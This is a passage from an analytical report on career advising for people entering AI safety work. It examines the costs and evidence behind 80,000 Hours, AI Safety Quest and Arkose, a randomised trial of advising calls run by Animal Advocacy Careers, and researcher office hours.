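Recent plans imply fewer calls per adviser than the advert does. At the end of 2025, the four advisers aimed to hold roughly 300 calls between them in the first quarter of 2026. That is 75 each, or about six a week, which would be 300 per adviser over a year. The difference may arise because the advert describes a full week of calls, while the quarterly target allows for holidays and other duties. The advert was for up to three more advisers, and Arden Koehler, who coordinated the organisation's 2026 hiring announcement, wrote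 that staff capacity was still one of its biggest bottlenecks.

An adviser who takes twelve calls a week also has to prepare for them and follow up. In 2023, one adviser estimated that each advisee took 2.25 hours, including preparation, notes, introductions and later emails. At that rate, eleven advisees a week would take about 25 hours. Huon Porteous, who also worked as an adviser, described a typical day as about an hour of preparation, three hours of calls and an hour of follow-up, which also comes to about 25 hours a week. Advisers spend the rest of their time on projects and keeping up with the field.

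80,000 Hours reports costs only for the whole organisation, which spent about $10.4 million in 2024. Dividing that by the number of calls would include the cost of the podcast and the job board. Salaries give a rough minimum for advising alone. A London adviser earns £105,000 to £125,000, or about £190 to £280 per call at the advert's pace and £350 to £420 at 300 calls a year. The real cost is higher because it also includes managing advisers, reviewing applications and attracting applicants. In 2024 the organisation spent about $3 million on marketing for all its programmes and planned to cut this to about $1 million a year.

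### Scoring changes of plan

For several years, 80,000 Hours measured its effect by scoring plan changes. It counted people who said they had changed their career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more impact as a result. Staff gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much the person's impact had grown. Changes for the worse could score negative points.

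In the notes to the 2018 review, a typical 100-point change was someone taking a promising job in a priority field largely because of 80,000 Hours, for example as an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety might earn 10 points, since such a person had roughly a 10% chance of reaching a 100-point job. Switching degree subject might earn 1. Two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 therefore came to:

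(2 × 10) + (1 × 1) = 21 points

A single 100-point change would add nearly five times as much as those three people together, so the total depended heavily on a few judgements at the top of the scale. For the largest changes, staff interviewed the person and often asked others in the field to estimate the value. They lowered a score if the person didn't follow through.

In *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, published in 2016, 80,000 Hours divided about £700,000 of spending by just over 1,500 points and got roughly £470 a point. On that basis, a 10-point change cost £4,700. The calculation covered all of the organisation's work, including the website, so it doesn't show what a call achieved.

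The scores also left open how to share credit. In an example from the 2018 notes, someone called Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of good after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both groups, each can claim all 50 units because the change wouldn't have happened without it, and together they claim 100. If help from either group would have been enough, neither made a difference on its own and both get zero, even though the change still did 50 units of good. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this problem and had not found a better system. Kenton's move had several such contributors, including the career guide, the community and the advising session.

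From 2019 the organisation used two other measures. A "criteria-based plan change" was a new job or course that the person would have had at least a 30% chance of not taking without 80,000 Hours. "Top plan changes" were the few that seemed most valuable. Staff studied each of these and estimated how many years of the person's most productive work it had added to important problems, adjusting for how valuable the work was and how much of the change was due to 80,000 Hours. In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours (2020) reported a net increase of 11 top plan changes and 188 criteria-based ones. Its estimate of plan changes per staff member for 2018–2019 was 20% lower than it had been a year earlier.

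Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022, preferred to weigh case studies alongside surveys and figures on how people used the services, rather than rely on the case study estimates alone. He said the estimates took hundreds of hours to produce and came out years after the event. People scoring the same case often disagreed, and one person could score it differently on another day. 80,000 Hours staff did most of the interviews, which might have made people more generous, and outsiders could not check the case studies because they were private.

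The organisation's user surveys have a different weakness, which is how they recruit respondents. For the 2022 survey, 80,000 Hours emailed all its advisees and some rejected applicants, and advertised the survey widely online. It also wrote to people it already knew it had helped to get a job, and team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. About half of the 2,138 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 had made a criteria-based plan change, most often crediting the website. Recruiting this way is a sensible way to find success stories, but it will overstate how common they are.

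### The 95% and 76% figures

80,000 Hours makes two stronger claims on its advising page. It says that 95% of the people it has advised would recommend it to a friend, and that 76% "changed their career plans to something higher impact". It doesn't say there when it asked, how it worded the questions, how many people it contacted or how many replied. The figures follow the words "Of the thousands of people we've advised", but it would be surprising if all of them had answered. The older version of the page, which has a different team of advisers, gives the same two percentages, so they probably aren't updated continuously.

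If only a third of advisees answered, those who reported a better plan could be as few as 25% of everyone advised. The claim also combines a fact, that the person's plans changed, with their opinion that the new plan is better. It doesn't show that they carried out the new plan, or that they would have kept the old one without the call.

The 95% is easier to believe, because other ratings are similarly high. The average usefulness rating stayed close to 6 out of 7 for five years, even as the number of calls more than quadrupled. In 2023 one adviser reported that 97% of their advisees had rated the call at least 4 ("somewhat useful") and 75% had rated it 6 or 7. Those figures also lack response counts, and the feedback form sent to advisees straight after a call is not anonymous. Still, they make it likely that most people who reply are satisfied. They don't support the 76% in the same way,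 since a call can be useful because it confirms that someone's plan is good.

### Objections and replies

80,000 Hours encourages many people to apply for advising but rejects most of them. When a commenter pointed this out in 2023, an adviser replied that attracting many applicants helps the team find the people they can help most. The team also stressed that rejection is a poor guide to someone's prospects. Whether an adviser can help may depend on whether they know of a suitable job that month, and some of the advisers had once been turned down for a call themselves. Rejected applicants can reapply after six months.

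This is a fair account of what a rejection means, but being rejected can still hurt. Alex Lawsen, who had managed the advisers until shortly before that discussion, wrote that among the few people who reported harm from the service, the most common reason was feeling demotivated after a rejection. Newcomers with no contacts in the field may take it hardest, because they have fewer people to tell them that it means little. 80,000 Hours often refers rejected applicants to someone else or to further reading.

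Another complaint is that advisers tell everyone to work on AI safety. In 2023 the advisers replied that they discuss several problems and leave the choice to the advisee, though they kept no statistics to confirm this. They also said they were more likely to point people towards AI safety than away from it. The criticism matters less to someone who has already chosen alignment, but the organisation's views could still affect advice about timing. A PhD that starts in 2027 might finish in 2032, which seems late to an adviser who expects AGI around then. The engineer could ask when the adviser expects AGI, and whether the advice would change if it came ten years later.

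A commenter also worried that advisers know too little about a person after a few pages and one call, and that advisees may hesitate to disagree with someone who recommends candidates to employers. Lawsen agreed that advising well is hard. He said the team recorded most calls with permission, and that he had given detailed feedback on more than 100 and had twice spent five to ten hours investigating concerns about advisers. He found that he relieved pressure on people more often than he added to it, though he acknowledged that people who felt pressured might be less likely to tell him.

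It is harder for donors to judge whether the calls are worth their cost. Any outside estimate depends mainly on how much one values an extra year of AI safety work. A donor who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous will put that value close to zero, and one who fears that safety researchers at AI companies help speed up risky development might even make it negative. 80,000 Hours published no new cost-effectiveness estimate with its review of 2021 and 2022, partly because donors either gave such estimates little weight or preferred to do their own analysis. Donors who want to do their own, however, can't see the private case studies. Mayer thought that cost-effectiveness per staff member had fallen since 2020, but he was unsure by how much.

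Better evidence on what a call changes would at least narrow the disagreement. Since 80,000 Hours has far more applicants than slots, it could choose at random among applicants near the threshold, then compare the careers of those who got a call and those who didn't a few years later. Animal Advocacy Careers has already tested hour-long calls in a similar style, as it reports in *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*.

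## Calls devoted to AI safety: AI Safety Quest and Arkose

80,000 Hours turns away most applicants and advises some people who want to work on problems other than AI. AI Safety Quest and Arkose set up calls only about AI safety. AI Safety Quest's volunteers talk to people of any background who are just getting interested in the field. Arkose's staff talked to people who already had machine learning experience, until the organisation closed in 2025 for lack of money.

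### AI Safety Quest's navigation calls

AI Safety Quest's volunteer "navigators" offer half-hour video "navigation calls" to people at various levels of experience. The AISafety.com directory, *Advisors*, warns that 80,000 Hours rejects some applications but has no such warning for AI Safety Quest. The engineer with the flattery experiment could probably get a call just by asking.

A navigator would help her map out the areas she might work on, choose skills to develop and decide on next steps. The navigator would also explain how organisations and programmes differ, and try to put her in touch with people whose skills complement hers. She has been working alone in the evenings, so finding a collaborator might be the most useful result of the call.

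In autumn 2025, AI Safety Quest advertised for two volunteer navigators. Navigators commit to at least three hours a week for six months and hold one to four calls a week. Four calls take two hours, which leaves an hour for preparation and learning about the field. A volunteer who held four calls a week would complete about 100 in six months, and a full-time adviser at 80,000 Hours would complete the same number in nine or ten weeks.

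The organisation looks for people who listen well, enjoy learning about the field and can handle scheduling and simple records. It helps if they have been through a difficult career change. They don't need to know much about alignment research, and according to the advert, navigators "typically are not experts" in AI safety. AI Safety Quest trains them in peer advising and in finding their way around the field, though the advert gives no details of the training. In 2026 it was still looking for volunteers for advising and other projects, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

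Someone who changed careers last year may remember what was confusing better than a senior researcher does, and beginners may find it easier to admit to a peer that they have never heard of a famous paper. But a volunteer who has changed careers only once may recommend whatever worked for them, and neither the volunteer nor the beginner may know enough to notice if that advice is out of date.

Much of a navigator's job is pointing people to existing resources. In a comment on *New homepage for AI safety resources*, which announced a redesign of AISafety.com, AI Safety Quest organiser Chris Lonsberry wrote that navigators share that site more than any other resource, and that about a third of their calls could be guided tours of it. A tour can help even regular visitors. The site's maintainers had learned that many of them knew only one or two of its ten resource pages, and often found the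 others useful once someone showed them.

AI Safety Quest doesn't seem to have published how many calls it has held, how participants rated them or what they did afterwards. Outsiders can't tell whether it has spoken to a hundred people or several thousand. Its navigators track some basic data, so it could probably publish a count fairly easily.

### Earlier coaching and a mentoring pilot

AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, used to do some of this work. It coached undergraduates, software engineers, independent researchers and others trying to enter the field, and would talk to almost anyone. It also sent a newsletter, ran an online chat group and helped other projects manage their grants.

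JJ, who ran AI Safety Support, eventually announced that the charity was on an "indefinite pause". It had run out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, and JJ was burnt out. The fund was itself short of money, but a private donor who could have paid for another year assumed that it was slow because it had doubts about the charity, and hesitated. JJ did not learn of the fund's shortage until a few days after announcing the pause, and thought that knowing earlier could have solved the problem with the donor.

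The charity continued to support several other projects. One commenter on JJ's announcement welcomed AI Safety Quest as a volunteer-run group that performs several of AI Safety Support's main duties. *Lots of Links* (Linsefors, 2024), a directory of AI safety resources, recommends that newcomers who feel overwhelmed contact AI Safety Quest.

Lonsberry has said that mentorship is one of the most common requests from people who book a half-hour navigation call. In 2024, AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS, a mentoring scheme for young scientists, started a mentorship pilot. According to *Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS)* (2024), the organisers planned to match each newcomer with a volunteer mentor for six one-hour meetings over three months. Mentees could ask for technical help as well as career advice.

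That is twelve times as long as a navigation call, and the gaps between meetings are useful too. The engineer could have shown a mentor her results, spent two weeks running the missing comparison and brought back the new numbers. The mentor would already have known the experiment, so the two of them could have spent the whole second meeting discussing whether the new result was convincing.

Sci.STEPS's *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia* reports that the pairs met about six times on average and that mentees were very positive, but it gives no survey scores or number of pairs. The volunteer organisers wanted to run the programme again, but many had taken new jobs or started other demanding projects. They decided instead to include AI safety mentors in the main Sci.STEPS scheme, which usually has more mentees than mentors.

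### Whom Arkose spoke to

Vael Gates, a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, founded Arkose to help professors, PhD students, and industry researchers and engineers start working on technical AI safety. When Gates announced the calls publicly, Arkose told people outside those groups not to apply unless they were at least mid-career. The engineer might have qualified if she trained models at work, but if she built websites, Arkose would probably have turned her away despite her evening experiments.

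Arkose recruited most participants by cold email. It collected the names of people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. It then selected those most likely to benefit from a call and emailed 200 to 500 of them a week to offer one. About 2.3% responded. Arkose reported in its closing statement that 179 calls came from these emails, so at that response rate it must have emailed at least 7,800 people. The other participants applied through Arkose's website or were referred, some by MATS and 80,000 Hours.

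The emails reached people whom other advisers would probably have missed. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, Arkose estimated that 46% of the people it had spoken to after emailing them had known nothing about AI safety beforehand. Another 25% had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the subject. Most of them could do research but had not decided to work on AI safety, unlike the aspiring alignment researcher who already reads papers and wants to know how to get a job.

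Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 people, 96% of whom had only one call. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and ranged from 10 to 79 minutes.

Arkose's staff adapted each call to what the person knew. With someone new to the subject, they began with why advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, then described safety research close to the person's specialty and ways to get involved. Many academics had secure jobs and didn't want career coaching, so it helped to explain that AI safety is a serious field, with papers at the top conferences and money for research. Staff often told professors about grants they could apply for. People who already knew the field got more specific advice about what safety organisations needed and what to do next.

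Arkose also offered to help for six months after the call, for example by sending new opportunities or discussing options that had come up. It invited people to set goals and have staff check on their progress, and 114 people did.

### Who could judge a technical project

AI Safety Quest doesn't claim that its navigators can assess research. A navigator might happen to know enough to spot the flaw in the engineer's test questions, but the engineer would have no reason to expect it. The navigator could help her more by finding someone who tests language models. The mentoring pilot was better suited to research feedback, because its organisers tried to match mentors to the help mentees wanted.

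Arkose came closer. Its staff gave feedback on people's plans for entering the field, and it thought anyone running the calls needed some technical understanding of safety research. Wolfgang Slany, a professor at Graz University of Technology, said in a testimonial on Arkose's website that the call had been a good opportunity to discuss his ideas and get feedback on them. Organisations choose their testimonials, so this doesn't show how common such feedback was. An idea is also easier to discuss in half an hour than an experiment, because discussing an experiment requires looking at the data and the comparison behind it.

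Arkose didn't offer to review experiments on its calls. It introduced people who wanted to discuss a project more closely to outside experts with similar research interests, and had 41 experts on its list by the time it closed. This was sensible, given that Victoria Brook, who took over from Gates in 2024, had a background in medicine and neuroscience and had previously worked at AI Safety Quest, among other organisations. She might well have noticed that the engineer's experiment lacked a control, but a specialist could better judge whether its measure of flattery was any good.

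Arkose published some results of these introductions in an earlier funding application. Six weeks after making an introduction, it asked people how it had gone. Of the 14 who gave feedback, five had still not spoken to the expert, which suggests that introductions often don't lead to a conversation. Of the nine who had, six rated the connection valuable and three extremely valuable. Nine experts who had spoken to someone through an introduction also gave feedback, and seven were positive. These numbers are small, and they don't show whether anyone received useful criticism of a project or just an overview of the field.

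### How many people said the call helped

After each person's first call, Arkose sent a feedback form asking how much they thought the call would change their involvement in AI safety. In the final figures, 52% of participants had answered, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement. The share of all participants known to have said so is therefore:

0.52 × 0.78 = 0.406

That is about 41%, or 126 of the 311. The other 48% of participants didn't answer, and the true share depends on what they would have said:

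| Share of non-respondents who would have said "accelerated" | Share of all participants |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Half | 65% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 89% |

Neither extreme is likely. Someone who found the call a waste of time may not fill in the form, but a busy professor who enjoyed it may not either. If at least a fifth of the non-respondents would have given the favourable answer, which seems quite likely, the favourable share among all participants passes 50%. So Arkose could reasonably believe that most participants thought the call would speed them up, though it couldn't know that the share was close to 78%.

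The result changed little over time. Arkose reported a figure of 79% among 86 respondents after its first 161 calls, and 77% among 115 respondents after 223. The second figure includes the earlier calls, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. About half of participants didn't respond at each stage, so more calls didn't reduce the uncertainty from non-response.

Most of the reported changes were modest. Arkose's *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)* (2024), a job advert from that autumn, gave results from 99 respondents out of 188 calls. For 62%, the acceleration was at most three months. Another 13% reported between three months and a year, and 3% reported a significant change in trajectory. These last two groups total about 16 people, or roughly 9% of the calls. Arkose considered one to three months a great outcome for a senior researcher such as a professor.

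Even if everyone had answered, the effect would still be self-reported. People filled in the form shortly after the call, before they had much chance to do anything differently, so they were mostly predicting their own behaviour. An enthusiastic researcher might intend to start a safety project next month and then spend the next year on existing commitments.

Some participants also had no clear plan to compare with. A professor who already meant to apply for an AI safety grant in October, but decides after the call to apply in July, can reasonably say that it saved her three months. A professor who had never heard of the field can't say when, or whether, he would otherwise have entered it. "Up to three months" could greatly understate the call's effect if it leads him to change direction, but if he loses interest after reading two papers, the call hasn't accelerated anything.

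Arkose also compared its two callers. Of 38 people who gave feedback after talking to Brook, 76% said the call had accelerated their involvement, compared with 79% for Gates. Arkose concluded that the quality of the calls was similar, and Gates, who had reviewed a number of Brook's calls, was enthusiastic about how the organisation was doing. The scores are compatible with that conclusion, but they would also be similar if most people answered favourably after any friendly, well-informed conversation. In that case, the question wouldn't help much to distinguish a good call from an average one.

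### What people did in the next six months

In a second form, sent six months after the call, Arkose asked what people had actually done. It had received 12 responses by the time it had held 223 calls. Five respondents had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done new research that they said they would not otherwise have done.

These outcomes are more useful than an expected acceleration, especially the research. But only 12 people responded, and Arkose didn't say how many it had sent the form to. The five applicants are about 2% of the 223 calls, although that comparison is too harsh because many of the calls had taken place less than six months earlier. The applicants also may not get the jobs, since Arkose acknowledged that many of the best openings in the field are very competitive.

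In its 2025 appeal, Arkose said that the later responses showed people taking a variety of concrete actions. It offered to send donors summaries of calls with especially high or low impact. It had earlier offered examples of calls that people found actively unhelpful, though it thought such calls were rare. Few organisations volunteer their failures to donors, and a donor would probably learn more from reading several summaries of each kind than from the 78% figure.

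### Why Arkose closed

Arkose started with $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023 and later received another $10,000 from it. It needed about $25,000 a month, and estimated that a year of at least 300 calls would cost around $1,000 per call, including its website and other work. If it spent both grants in full, the cost so far was about $2,200 for each of the 311 people. That figure includes the months of preparation before the first calls, so a second year might have been cheaper.

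Whether either price is reasonable depends on what happened after the calls. One experienced researcher who moved into alignment and stayed could justify hundreds of calls that had no effect. Even $1,000 was a lot if the calls mainly helped people find a reading list a month earlier.

By 2025 Arkose was asking for at least $200,000 to continue for a year. Several funders had said it was close to their bar, but it didn't raise the money. In its closing statement, Arkose said it had applied to all the major funders interested in this kind of work, and to several minor ones, and had received little or no feedback. With little time left before its money ran out, it chose to close rather than redesign its work for funders whose objections it didn't know.

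A commenter asked why such positive survey results hadn't persuaded funders. Arkose didn't know but suggested that funders might worry that poor outreach could put senior researchers off AI safety, doing more harm than leaving them alone. Another commenter thought Arkose had been doing a good job in a niche that nobody else filled. They regretted that funders hadn't explained themselves, but accepted that funders have good reasons not to comment on every rejection.

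Arkose had itself described some possible weaknesses in its earlier application, including the small number of suitable people to contact. Its response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Brook took over. Arkose blamed this partly on having already written to the most promising people, and partly on the time difference between Britain and the United States, where many of the researchers lived. It also admitted that a mid-career change of research direction might be too much to expect after a single call, and that AI safety might be short only of exceptionally good researchers. Arkose thought approaching senior people would still make sense in that case.

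Another reader of the closing statement asked whether Arkose had tracked participants' career changes or relevant publications. Arkose replied that privacy concerns made it hard to share individual successes, and posted a graph of answers to the six-month form. It didn't say whether it had counted publications. Papers are public, so Arkose could have searched for safety research by all 311 participants, including those who never filled in a form, and published only the total, though it would still have needed a comparison group.

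## A randomised trial of career advising calls

Arkose's participants could only guess what they would have done without a call. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving animals' lives, tried to measure the effect of its own calls by turning away half of its applicants at random. The calls lasted about an hour and resembled those of 80,000 Hours. The charity published the results in September 2021, and nobody seems to have run a similar trial with aspiring alignment researchers since.

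### How the trial worked

The charity received 134 applications for a call. It picked 68 applicants at random and sent them a booking link, and 62 of them had a call. The other 66 got an email apologising that no call was available. The charity surveyed both groups six months after they applied. It had registered its plans publicly beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

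Because invitations were assigned at random, the two groups should have started out about equally motivated, experienced and well connected, so any large difference six months later would probably come from the calls.

Over roughly the same period, Animal Advocacy Careers ran a second trial, which tested an online course. It invited 161 of the 321 applicants. The course lasted about nine weeks, covered the basics of animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy, and ended with help writing a career plan. Of those invited, 120 completed at least a tenth of the course and 42 finished it.

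In both trials, the charity compared the people it had invited, whether or not they took part, with the people it had turned away. The six people who never had a call therefore still counted as part of the call group. Leaving them out would have made the calls look better than they were, because people who ignore a booking link are probably less keen on changing career than those who use it. The control group contains people like that too, but nobody can identify and remove them, because they never got a link.

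However, the comparison understates the effect on people who took part. This hardly matters for the calls, since 91% of those invited had one, but it matters more for the course, which only 26% of those invited finished.

### What changed after six months

The survey covered four outcomes:

- **Attitudes**, such as which problems people thought most important and how they felt about effective altruism.
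- **Career plans**, including plans for study, internships, the next job and the long term.
- **Career-related behaviours**, such as applying for a position, starting a new role or joining a directory of animal advocates.
- **Self-assessed impact**, a single question about how changes to their career plans had affected the good they expected to do.

For each outcome, the charity subtracted the control group's average score from the invited group's. The calls raised the behaviour score by 1.05 points and self-assessed impact by 0.48. Their effect on career plans was close to the course's effect of 0.67 but was not statistically significant. Neither service had much effect on attitudes. The charity was a little disappointed, but pointed out that someone can already have the right attitudes and still not know which job to look for.

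For the calls, the difference in behaviour came mostly from about one extra person in ten reporting each of the following: a new role they thought would help animals, a substantial change in how much they donated or volunteered, several in-depth conversations about their career, and joining the directory. An extra two in ten had changed which charities they supported. The 0.48 for self-assessed impact is about what would result if a quarter of the group moved up one step, for example from "no change" to "somewhat higher impact".

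A new role is clearly worth having. Joining a directory or talking to more people about one's career is a less impressive outcome, because an adviser may well suggest those steps during the call. Part of the 1.05 may therefore reflect only people following simple suggestions.

Chance can also produce large differences between groups of this size. Suppose 20% of the control group and 30% of the invited group had found a new role, and everyone had answered the survey. The 95% confidence interval for that ten-point difference would run from about 5 points in favour of the control group to about 25 points in favour of the invited group. Animal Advocacy Careers warned that few of the differences on individual questions were significant and that readers should not take them literally.

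Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the 2024 EA Survey figures, reanalysed the data using different methods. It found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant for either service. The calls may still have had an effect, but differences this large could fairly easily have arisen by chance, and whether they pass the usual threshold depends on the statistical method. After running further analyses, the charity was somewhat reassured that the effects were real, though it had originally predicted larger ones.

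### Who answered the survey

A bigger problem is that many people did not complete both the first survey and the follow-up, and more dropped out of the control group than the invited group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the charity could compare only the people who answered the follow-up, and they may have differed between the two groups.

Suppose each group has 60 people, the calls do nothing, and 20 people in each group find a new role. In the invited group, 45 people answer the survey and 15 of them have a new role, so the survey rate is correct, at 33%. Only 30 people in the control group answer. If those who found a role see no reason to write back to a charity that turned them down, perhaps only five of the 30 have one, or 17%, and the calls seem to have doubled people's chances. But if discouraged people are the ones who stop answering, the control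 group's rate might be 15 of 30, or 50%, which would make the calls seem harmful.

The economist David Reinstein, who had commented on drafts of the report, made this his main criticism when it came out. He recalled that the people who remained in the two groups differed in characteristics they had before the trial began, which he took as a sign that dropout had made the groups less alike. He thought the charity should have been more tentative, and that nobody could be confident that either service had an effect.

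Reinstein suggested calculating how far the dropout could have distorted the results, using the method in Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2005), a study of Job Corps, a large US job training programme. Researchers can see wages only for people who have jobs, and the training may affect who has one. Similarly, an invitation to a call may affect who answers a survey.

Lee's method trims the group with more answers until the response rates match, once in the least favourable way and once in the most favourable. In the example above, 45 invited people and 30 controls answered. The method assumes that an invitation never makes anyone less likely to answer, so the 15 extra respondents must be people who answered only because they were invited, but nobody knows which 15 they are. Suppose that 18 of the 45 invited respondents (40%) have a new role, compared with nine of the 30 controls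 (30%), so the calls seem to add ten percentage points.

| Which 15 invited respondents are removed | Invited group with a new role | Difference from control group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 45 (40%) | +10 points |
| 15 people with a new role | 3 of 30 (10%) | −20 points |
| 15 people without one | 18 of 30 (60%) | +30 points |

In this invented example, the true difference among people who would have answered either way could be anywhere from −20 to +30 points, even before allowing for chance. Reinstein warned that the real bounds would probably be very wide too. Jamie Harris, who wrote the report, agreed with much of the criticism, including that uneven dropout was a substantial problem.

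### Checking LinkedIn instead

The charity also looked up participants on LinkedIn, a source of evidence that did not depend on who answered. It compared their roles when they applied with their roles 7.5 to 13 months later, in late July or early August 2021. It considered the results promising for both the calls and the course.

This method avoids the survey's worst problem and removes any temptation to give a friendly adviser a generous answer. But someone has to judge whether one role is better for animals than another, which the charity acknowledged was subjective. Reinstein recommended leaving that judgement to an outsider who didn't know which group each person was in, or to an AI system. A call might also prompt people to update their profiles, which would make them appear to have changed jobs more often than the control group. And 13 months is short for a career change, since someone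 who decided after a call to take a master's degree might still have been studying.

Reinstein wanted the charity to keep checking the profiles in later years. He also suggested paying people enough that nearly everyone would answer another survey. Either would be fairly cheap compared with a new trial, since the random assignment has already taken place.

### Calls or a course

Setting up and running the calls took about 15 weeks of full-time work, and the course took about ten. Because the course attracted many more applicants, the calls took about three and a half times as much staff time per applicant. Much of the work on the course only had to be done once, and each extra student added almost no time. Each extra person advised took about two hours, including preparation and follow-up, close to the 2.25 hours that an 80,000 Hours adviser estimated.

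The charity guessed that calls did slightly more for each person but that the course was slightly more cost-effective. In its rough model, a larger version of the course was about twice as cost-effective as a larger version of the calls, but the charity put little weight on this figure because small changes to the inputs altered it so much. The model also did not count participants' time, which was about an hour for a call and ten hours for the course.

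Reinstein thought the report spent too long on this comparison. Animal Advocacy Careers had randomly assigned people to a call or no call, and to the course or no course, but it had never randomly assigned them to one service or the other. It had designed the course mainly for people new to effective animal advocacy and the calls for those who knew a little more, so even a perfect pair of trials would have shown only how each service affected its own applicants.

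Later figures favour the calls. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity Evaluation*, a review published in January 2024, used the charity's count of people who had found relevant jobs after using its services. Staff interviewed these people and adjusted the count for how important each job was and how likely the person was to have found one anyway. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) describes one adjusted placement as roughly equivalent to a top candidate appearing from nowhere and taking an average job at an effective animal charity. By late 2023, the results looked like this:

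| Service | Placements before adjustment | Adjusted placements | Cost per adjusted placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 22.1 | 14.6 | $3,056 |
| Online course | 31.9 | 8.4 | $6,335 |

More people had found jobs after the course, but staff thought the course had usually made less difference. Two staff members estimated the chance that each person would not have found a job in the movement within five years without help. They sometimes disagreed, for example giving the same person 50% and 25%. Charity Entrepreneurship calculated that lowering every estimate by ten percentage points would cut the total for all the charity's services from 39.9 adjusted placements to 29.9. Charity Entrepreneurship had also helped to found the charity it was reviewing.

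The placement figures have no control group, so they can't establish how much advising calls affected people's careers. People may also remember an hour with an adviser more vividly than a lesson in an online course, and give it more credit. But the figures cover several years, which is useful because careers change slowly.

The charity now considers the trial a mistake. It had to wait months for the results, turned away people it might have helped, and then paused its calls for a year because the course looked easier to expand. It later decided that the calls were more likely to have a major influence on someone's career, and that many people who made big changes had needed more than one conversation. The trial was only partly to blame for the pause. It had found tentative signs that both services worked, and the charity favoured the course based on the comparison that Reinstein had warned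 against. The charity may also have become too confident in its results. When Animal Advocacy Careers advertised the course in 2022, it cited "an unusually strong body of evidence" that the course helped people change their plans and find new roles.

The calls have since resumed. According to *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, the charity offers 30- to 60-minute conversations with email follow-up and advises at least 275 people a year.

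### Other research on career counselling

Psychologists have studied career counselling for decades, mostly with students and people unsure what work to do. *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis of many such studies. People who received help scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received help would score higher than about 63% of the comparison group.

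That modest but worthwhile effect makes it more plausible that the charity's calls had some influence. But the studies mostly measured how people felt about their careers, such as how decided they were and how confident they were about choosing. Someone can become more confident about a career in alignment without getting closer to a job in it. The analysis also covered several kinds of help, not just individual conversations.

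It does offer some evidence for talking to a person, since support from a counsellor was among the ingredients that seemed to matter most, along with clarifying one's values and learning how career decisions work. *What is best practice in careers education?*, a review from the Career Development Association of Australia, notes that an earlier meta-analysis picked out a different set of five ingredients, and advises treating both lists with caution.

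More recent work has similar limits. Charity Entrepreneurship cites a 2023 meta-analysis of nine studies with 1,433 participants, which found an effect of 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.65). The participants were school students, and some of the programmes were much longer than a call. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) covers a format closer to advising calls, most of which take place by video. It combines 14 studies with 1,721 participants, but its outcomes are also psychological, and not all of the studies were true experiments.

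### What carries over to alignment

The trial is most relevant to career advising. An adviser spends an hour asking about someone's plans and suggesting options, then follows up by email. This service is much the same whether the person wants to help animals or make AI safe. If the calls did lead people to apply for jobs and talk to more people in the field, calls about alignment could plausibly do the same.

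Whether those applications succeed depends on the jobs available. Animal charities need fundraisers, managers and lobbyists, and people with experience in another sector can often start straight away. An alignment team may want a research record that takes years to build, and fellowships are hard to get into. A call about alignment careers could therefore have the same effect on what people try but a smaller effect on what they achieve, at least within a year. The effect on what they achieve could also be larger, since software engineers who already have the right skills may only need to hear that a safety team is hiring.

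Advisers in the two fields also choose different people. Animal Advocacy Careers suspected that calls helped most when someone was already taking steps to help animals but did not yet know much about effective altruism. If this is right and also applies to AI, 80,000 Hours, which favours people who already know its material, may be turning away some of the people a call would help most. But the suspicion was based partly on subgroups of an already small sample, so it needs testing.

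The trial provides no evidence about research feedback, because none of its four outcomes measured the quality of anyone's work. Suppose an adviser tells the engineer that her flattery experiment lacks a comparison, and she spends the next month fixing it. Her attitudes, career plans and job stay the same, and she might lower her estimate of her own impact after learning that her result was weaker than she thought. The conversation would look useless or harmful in the survey, although it may have kept her from publishing a false claim.

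A trial for alignment would have to measure different things and include more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of people working in the field, it would need about 290 people in each group, more than four times as many as Animal Advocacy Careers had. A small service would take years to recruit that many, but 80,000 Hours has enough applicants to do so within a year, and could follow their careers on LinkedIn even if they didn't answer a survey.

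## Office hours held by researchers

Some researchers who hold office hours offer to criticise experiments, which career advisers rarely do, and a few would rather not discuss careers at all. But most of these researchers work on machine learning in general, and few alignment researchers have a standing offer for anyone to book a call.

### Machine learning researchers

Eric Jang was working on robotics at Google when he announced *Free Office Hours for Non-Traditional ML Researchers* (2020). He used "non-traditional" to mean people without a PhD, like himself. He had joined Google as a software engineer in 2016 and become a researcher by trying to work out why his team's robots weren't doing what they should. He thought it was getting harder for newcomers to break into research. Top PhD programmes usually wanted applicants who had already published at a leading conference, and there weren't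 enough mentors to teach people how to ask good questions and design experiments to answer them.

Applicants sent Jang a CV, a research idea in a couple of sentences and a note on what they wanted from him. They could then book 15-minute video calls every week or two. Jang meant to stand in for a PhD supervisor, so he offered help with choosing problems, designing experiments and writing papers, and stressed that he was less interested in giving career advice. He did not expect to write anyone's code or run their experiments. If he contributed a lot to a publishable project, or spent more than about ten hours on it (roughly nine months of weekly calls), he might ask to be a co-author.

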